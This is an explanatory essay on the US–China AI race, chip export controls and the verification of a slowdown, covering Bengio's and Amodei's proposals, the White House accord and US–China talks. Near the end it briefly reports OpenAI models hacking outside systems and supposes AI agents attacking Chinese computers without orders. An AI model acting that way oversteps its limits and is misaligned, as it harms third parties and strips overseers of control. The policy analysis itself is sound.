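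Bauschard, who agrees that the United States can't simply stop, complains that advocates of racing to win rarely say what winning means. One country might have the better model while the other has more robots, or has put AI into more of its factories and hospitals. Even an army of AI-driven drones needs minerals, factories and trained people. He would rather ask what one side could do to the other that the other couldn't detect, counter or recover from, and how long that advantage would last. Without an answer, nobody can estimate the first term in the comparison.

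How much worse extinction would be than permanent tyranny is a value judgement, so no experiment will settle it. Someone who cares mainly about people now alive may not see an enormous difference, while someone who cares about all future generations may think that even a terrible government is far better than no people at all, since governments can fall.

### How far behind is China?

In May 2026 Anthropic said the best American models were "at least several months" ahead of the best Chinese ones. By July it was warning that Chinese companies were closing the gap quickly (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). At the end of 2026 Chinese companies are still some months behind. American companies also have stronger unreleased models, so comparing public models may understate the gap.

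The difference in computing power is much larger. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog, estimates that the United States has about ten times as much as China, which amounts to a lead of one to two years. If each doubling of computing power adds the same amount of time to the lead, a safety rule that used up a tenth of American computing power would shorten that lead by only two to five weeks. Requiring companies to test their models thoroughly would therefore reduce the lead much less than stopping development for a year.

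Export controls are one reason for the difference. Since 2019 the US government has worked with the Dutch government to keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, and since 2022 it has restricted sales of the best AI chips to Chinese firms. Feith says that Nvidia's leading chips are now five to eight times as powerful as the best from Huawei, its main Chinese competitor. He cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 1% to 2% as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor in China's progress that the United States can control.

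If ten times the computing power is worth one to two years, the gap between American and Chinese models should be more than some months. Anthropic says it is smaller because the export controls are being evaded. Feith cites an estimate that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought into China computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s, Nvidia's top chip of 2022. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the computing power China had. Chinese companies have also rented American chips in foreign data centres. And they use what American companies call distillation attacks, putting huge numbers of questions to an American model through fake accounts and training their own models on the answers.

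Washington has been inconsistent too. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip designed for that market. It allowed the sales again in July. In December it also approved sales of the more powerful H200, though China had received none of those chips by April 2026.

The controls didn't apply to rented chips because they covered the sale of chips, not remote access to them. The Biden administration restricted remote access in its final days, but the Trump administration withdrew the restriction and had not replaced it when Feith testified in June 2026.

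Critics say that controls push China to build its own chip industry. Feith answers that China would have tried anyway, since it came to dominate solar panels, batteries and electric cars without any comparable controls. This shows that controls aren't the only cause of Chinese self-reliance, but they may still speed it up. His stronger evidence is that Chinese executives keep saying in public that they are short of chips, even though their government would rather they didn't.

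Anthropic thinks closing the leaks could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. This depends on leaks being the main reason China keeps up. If Chinese engineers have learned to do more with less computing power, closing the leaks would gain less time. Anthropic replies that finding such improvements also takes a lot of computing power, so a country short of chips will find fewer of them.

If American models improved more slowly, companies that use distillation to learn from them would have less to learn from. *America First*, an essay on Substack, suggests that if American companies slowed together, foreign developers might slow as well and the lead could survive, though its author calls this speculation. Anthropic can't easily argue both that Chinese developers rely heavily on American models and that they would keep improving as fast without new ones. Chinese developers could still catch up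 by copying the last few months of American progress, but they would need their own research to take the lead.

Another benefit of export controls is that they can widen America's lead without making any American company go faster, so they need not add to the risk of losing control of AI as racing does. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that America has other ways to restrain China, and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei backs three bills to tighten the controls. But Beijing sees the controls as an attempt to hold China back, which makes it less willing to cooperate.

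### Would anyone spend the lead on safety?

Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it well. His own rule wouldn't allow that much extra time today. Suppose America leads by six months and its companies drop to half speed while China keeps its current pace. China would catch up after a year, and the slowdown would have gained only six months. With an 18-month lead, America could go at half speed for three years and gain 18 months. His plan therefore pairs pacing with export controls, and depends on those controls working.

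But several competing American companies share the lead over China, and no one can decide for all of them to use it to slow down. If Anthropic slowed for six months, Google and OpenAI would probably overtake it long before DeepSeek did. Anthropic is right that a Chinese rival close behind makes caution harder, but caution still wouldn't be easy if China were far behind. The companies would still need domestic rules, which Amodei also wants.

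American companies were already ahead in 2026, yet Amodei writes that AI began to advance drastically faster that summer because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. In Anthropic's good scenario for 2028, the American lead is still growing and reinforces itself each year. Tighter controls on China could produce that growth even if American companies took more care. The scenario gives democracies time to set rules, but it doesn't describe any company slowing down.

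Politicians have promised even less. Feith treats the lead as worth preserving for the sake of American power. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with President Trump against Amodei's plan to slow down. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, in Transformer, argues that the race story benefits the people who tell it. The day after Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, who ran Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win the AI war. The investor Marc Andreessen used the threat of Chinese domination to argue against safety regulation. Self-interest doesn't make them wrong about China, and Anthropic gave up some revenue in 2025 when it stopped serving Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. But self-interest is a reason to doubt that people who use China as an argument against regulation will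 accept regulation once China is far enough behind.

It is also unclear when that would be. Anthropic itself dislikes the word "race" because it expects a continuing contest with no finish line. If so, the leader never reaches a point where it has won and can safely turn to other things, and any time spent on caution can look like falling behind.

A very large lead might also be dangerous in itself. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American AI effort before the advantage became permanent.

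## Could companies and governments agree to slow down, and check that others do?

If all the leading developers slowed down together, none of them would have to choose between taking care and falling behind. Bengio has wanted this since 2023, and Amodei has wanted a version of it since September 2026. But anyone who keeps such an agreement needs to find out quickly if someone else is breaking it.

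### What Bengio wants governments to do

Bengio wants governments to license the companies that develop the most powerful models. A developer would have to convince independent experts that a model was safe before training it, and again before releasing it. The check before training matters because a model can do harm inside the company, or be stolen, before it is released. Developers would also have to report serious incidents and carry liability insurance.

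Insurance would deal with part of the externality. In the earlier example, a $1 billion safety measure lowers the chance of a huge accident by 0.1 percentage points. If the law made the company insure against $2 trillion of damage, the measure would save the insurer $2 billion in expected claims, so the insurer could offer a discount bigger than the measure's cost. But probably no insurer could pay out $2 trillion, and insurance couldn't compensate anyone after human extinction, so for the worst accidents Bengio has to rely on the checks before training and release.

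Bengio expects rigid rules to go out of date quickly, so he prefers broad legal principles that a regulator can apply to new risks, as the US Federal Aviation Administration does with aircraft. Regulators who lack the expertise could use tests designed by competing non-profits. The law could also put independent scientists and civil society groups on companies' boards.

In his October 2024 paper on security, Bengio argues that public goals should come before profit in the development of AGI. He thinks nationalisation is unlikely and suggests partnerships in which most frontier work happens under secure government oversight and companies sell safe products based on it. Internationally, he wants treaties and a network of non-profit laboratories in different countries, which governments would fund at arm's length and several countries would control jointly. One of his models is CERN, the European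 particle physics laboratory. Spreading the work over several countries would make it harder for any one government to keep the first superintelligence for itself.

Bengio admits that sharing the research would be awkward, because publishing some of it would make everyone's AI more powerful. A guardrail has to predict harm, and better prediction is itself a capability. The laboratories would therefore have to keep that research secret, and their member governments would have to trust each other with it. Without a treaty that also restrains the companies, the network could become another competitor in the race, although in the Chicago model a cautious public project can make private firms more careful.

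### Why the Baruch Plan failed

Many people think treaties like this don't work. Bengio agrees that they are difficult, and says that to succeed, the parties need a common interest in the treaty and a way to verify that the others comply. He also thinks people can learn from past failures, and mentions the Baruch Plan.

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch, speaking for the United States, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should own or manage all dangerous atomic activity, starting with the uranium mines. Only the authority would be allowed to research atomic explosives. Its inspectors could enter any country, and no government could veto the punishment of a country that broke the rules. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first, insisted on keeping its veto and objected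 to such intrusive inspections. The plan failed, and in 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

Bengio is interested in the plan because the United States was offering to share nuclear weapons research with its rival. That description is loose, since the research would have belonged to the international authority, but the plan is still a close precedent for his network of laboratories. Both countries had an interest in avoiding nuclear war, so his first condition was at least partly met, but they couldn't agree on the second.

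The plan had another problem that his two conditions don't cover. The United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were complete, and even then only its scientists would have known how to build them. Soviet leaders could reasonably see this as an offer of permanent second place. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse a pacing deal for the same reason, and thinks Washington must be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to get a mutual deal.

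Later nuclear agreements went about as far as verification allowed. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they could detect them from a distance. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections. An AI treaty might likewise have to start with limits on things a rival can count from outside.

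### Checking the chips

AI is mostly software, which is easy to change and hide, so Bengio would check the hardware that developers need to train it. The process might work like this:

1. Only a few companies can make the most advanced AI chips and the machines that produce them. Governments could require these companies to record every chip they sell and who bought it.
2. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips. A data centre of that size is hard to hide because of its power supply and cooling, so inspectors could find it and compare the chips inside with the register.
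3. Each chip would contain a lock. Before starting a large training job, it would look for a digital signature from an authority that both sides had chosen, and without the signature it wouldn't run the job.
4. Inspectors would return to look for tampering, because an owner who has the chip in his hands can try to remove the lock.

The checks don't have to be perfect. In the earlier example of two firms racing to AGI, each could expect 49 if both were Careful and 40 if both were Fast, while a firm that was Fast alone could expect 81. Suppose both promise to be Careful, and a firm that catches its rival cheating goes Fast as well. If p is the chance of catching the rival in time, cheating is worth 81(1 − p) + 40p, which is less than 49 only if p is above 78%. With an added penalty worth 40 for any cheating the other side catches, p needs to be only about 40%. A treaty with real penalties can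 therefore work even if inspections miss a fair amount of cheating. The difficult part is catching it in time, especially if recursive self-improvement lets the cheating firm get far ahead within months.

Bengio concedes that the scheme would fail if someone found a way to train AI with several orders of magnitude less computing power. If training that once took 50,000 chips needed only 50, a developer could hide them in a basement. The scheme also does little about stolen models, since using or adapting a finished model takes relatively little computing power and doesn't need the best chips. He therefore wants the leading companies to improve their physical and computer security very quickly, and treats chip controls as one layer of protection among several.

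Chips that companies have already sold don't have the lock, and many of them are in China, some through smuggling. Huawei would also have to put the same lock into its own chips. As old chips wear out or become obsolete, the register would cover more of the world's computing power, which is a reason to start it early.

In October 2024 Bengio wrote that there was no reliable way to verify an AI treaty, and that countries might not sign one until there was. In July 2026 *Pacing the Frontier*, from employees of AI companies, still called for an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. A willing company can already let outsiders in, and Amodei says Anthropic's outside evaluators have started work. They can watch how a company trains its models and check whether it keeps its promises. But a treaty between rivals would depend on someone being able to find a secret data centre in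 another country, which these evaluators can't do.

### Was 2023 too early?

Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023, when the pause letter asked for one, "made little sense" because researchers could have done little with the time. The models of the day couldn't act coherently on their own or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says researchers can learn a great deal from current models about how AI goes wrong.

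That is a good argument about laboratory research, but Bengio also wanted time for politics, because governments need years to set up laws and treaties. Amodei made a similar complaint in June 2026 in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello.

Amodei can be right that a pause would have achieved little, and Bengio can still be right that politicians wasted time they could have used to prepare. If the best time to slow down is when models are advanced enough to study but not yet able to do catastrophic damage, governments need their institutions ready by then. If that time was 2026 and the institutions take five years to build, governments should have started in 2021, which they could have done without stopping any training. A six-month pause would hardly have been long enough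 to build a treaty system.

### Amodei's three steps

In June 2026, Amodei saw international cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies using supply chains and export controls to wall themselves off from autocracies, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. In September, he broadened this view to include cooperation with the autocracies.

His September plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, each frontier company gives independent evaluators lasting access to its staff, models and training processes. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance without checks, with governments' help where the law would otherwise bar rivals from coordinating. Third, the democracies seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify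 it. Anthropic committed to the first step at once and asked governments to require it of the other companies.

On 30 November Amodei turned this into five principles for American legislation. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes most of the detail:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and would publish serious incidents.
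- Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test the models. The government could block a release, and could also stop a company from training a model or using it internally.
- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A company would have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable new model to improve its successors. An agency could lengthen the wait.
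- The government would pace the frontier. Amodei favours blocking models that reach certain levels of capability unless safety and security have improved to match.

Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, as Mowshowitz reports with approval. Bengio has been asking for something similar at home. But Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

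The waiting period is the most specific attempt to slow recursive self-improvement. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. He estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These delays are short partly because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on its own. If it kept this up throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. It has also postponed one large training run by six weeks, which causes a delay of two or three days in Lifland's model. He stresses that all these figures are very uncertain.

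Anthropic will slow down a little without waiting for its rivals, but it would take far more to gain the extra year or two that Amodei says could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks even two years would be too little, because making the risk very small would take many years. That is longer than America's lead over China, so he thinks the United States can't do it alone. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show Beijing that Washington is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would start again, but go only as fast as necessary to avoid losing. He would also rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research than use Amodei's capability thresholds. One advantage is that inspectors could measure computing power, whereas rivals could argue endlessly about whether a model was safe enough.

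### The White House accord

President Trump preferred promises, and on 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is Trump's name for AI in general. The one-page document provides for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The accord leaves room for later laws, and Amodei described it as only "a start".

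David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, was more satisfied, and wrote on X that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Two weeks earlier, he had argued that they should make their own products safe and slow down by themselves if necessary. In 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), a Chinese account of his Bloomberg interview, he objects to Amodei's request for an antitrust exemption because he sees safety as a basic duty that companies shouldn't bargain over. He was open to transparency and audit standards as long as the auditors were truly independent. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he would otherwise rely on product liability instead of official approval.

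This approach is attractive because companies can start today, while a treaty with China might take years or never come. Sacks can even cite Bengio, who told the Security Council that the companies could slow down if they wanted to. Sacks's suspicion of an antitrust exemption is also reasonable. He regards OpenAI and Anthropic as a duopoly, and two dominant companies that are allowed to agree to delay their products could use that permission to protect their profits.

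But he is asking each company to do alone what would put it at a competitive disadvantage. Liability helps only up to the value of the company, and a lawsuit comes after the damage. In the cheating example, a promise with no penalty needed a 78% chance of detection to hold, and the accord lets companies decide much of how they are checked. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, makes this complaint in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026). Basu notes that on the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If so, those executives had the information they needed to be more careful and didn't act on it.

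### Talks with China

In the same month, the United States and China agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed the hotline, which doesn't limit what either country builds but could stop a dangerous misunderstanding. For example, an American company's AI agents might attack Chinese computers without orders, and Beijing might take it for an act of war.

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and according to the Chinese account, AI should stay "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included that promise, Voice of America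 reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

This is some progress on the first of Bengio's two conditions and none on the second. Even the progress on the first is doubtful, because in September Trump had dismissed the fear that runaway AI threatens humanity and called the campaign for a slowdown politically motivated. A president who doesn't believe in the danger may still sign a treaty, but he has little reason to let foreign inspectors into American data centres.

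### Who should set the pace?

Dave Karpf, who studies political communication, thinks Amodei is the wrong person to design the rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere, but points out that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay selling the company's shares to the public. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors matter only because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He adds that evaluators who earn a fifth of what the Anthropic employees beside them earn will eventually apply for jobs there, and that the money to match Anthropic's salaries would probably have to come from Anthropic's own funders.

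Karpf overstates his case when he says Amodei would trust the industry to regulate itself. Even the September essay asked governments to require evaluators, and the November principles would let them block models. But Karpf's point about pay still holds, because a law can require evaluators and still leave them dependent on the companies for their pay. A government could avoid this by charging the companies a fee and hiring the evaluators itself.

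By the end of 2026, Amodei and Bengio agreed that a government should be able to stop a company from training a dangerous model. They still disagreed about who should build the most powerful AI. Amodei would leave it to private companies under public rules, while Bengio wants publicly governed laboratories to do much of the work.

Amodei would also use the chip supply chain to keep China behind, while Bengio hopes to use it to hold every country to the same rules. Bengio says a treaty must include a promise not to use AI to dominate others, and a share of the benefits for poorer countries, or they will have no reason to sign. Pursuing both aims is difficult because export controls could drive China to build a complete chip industry of its own, and governments would then lose the bottleneck that makes Bengio's register possible. But the controls also give Washington something to offer, such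 as access to locked chips in return for inspections.

Amodei, who believes in a race to the top, also trusts voluntary measures more than Bengio does. But his plan is fairly close to Bengio's view, because Anthropic can take only the first of the plan's three steps on its own.
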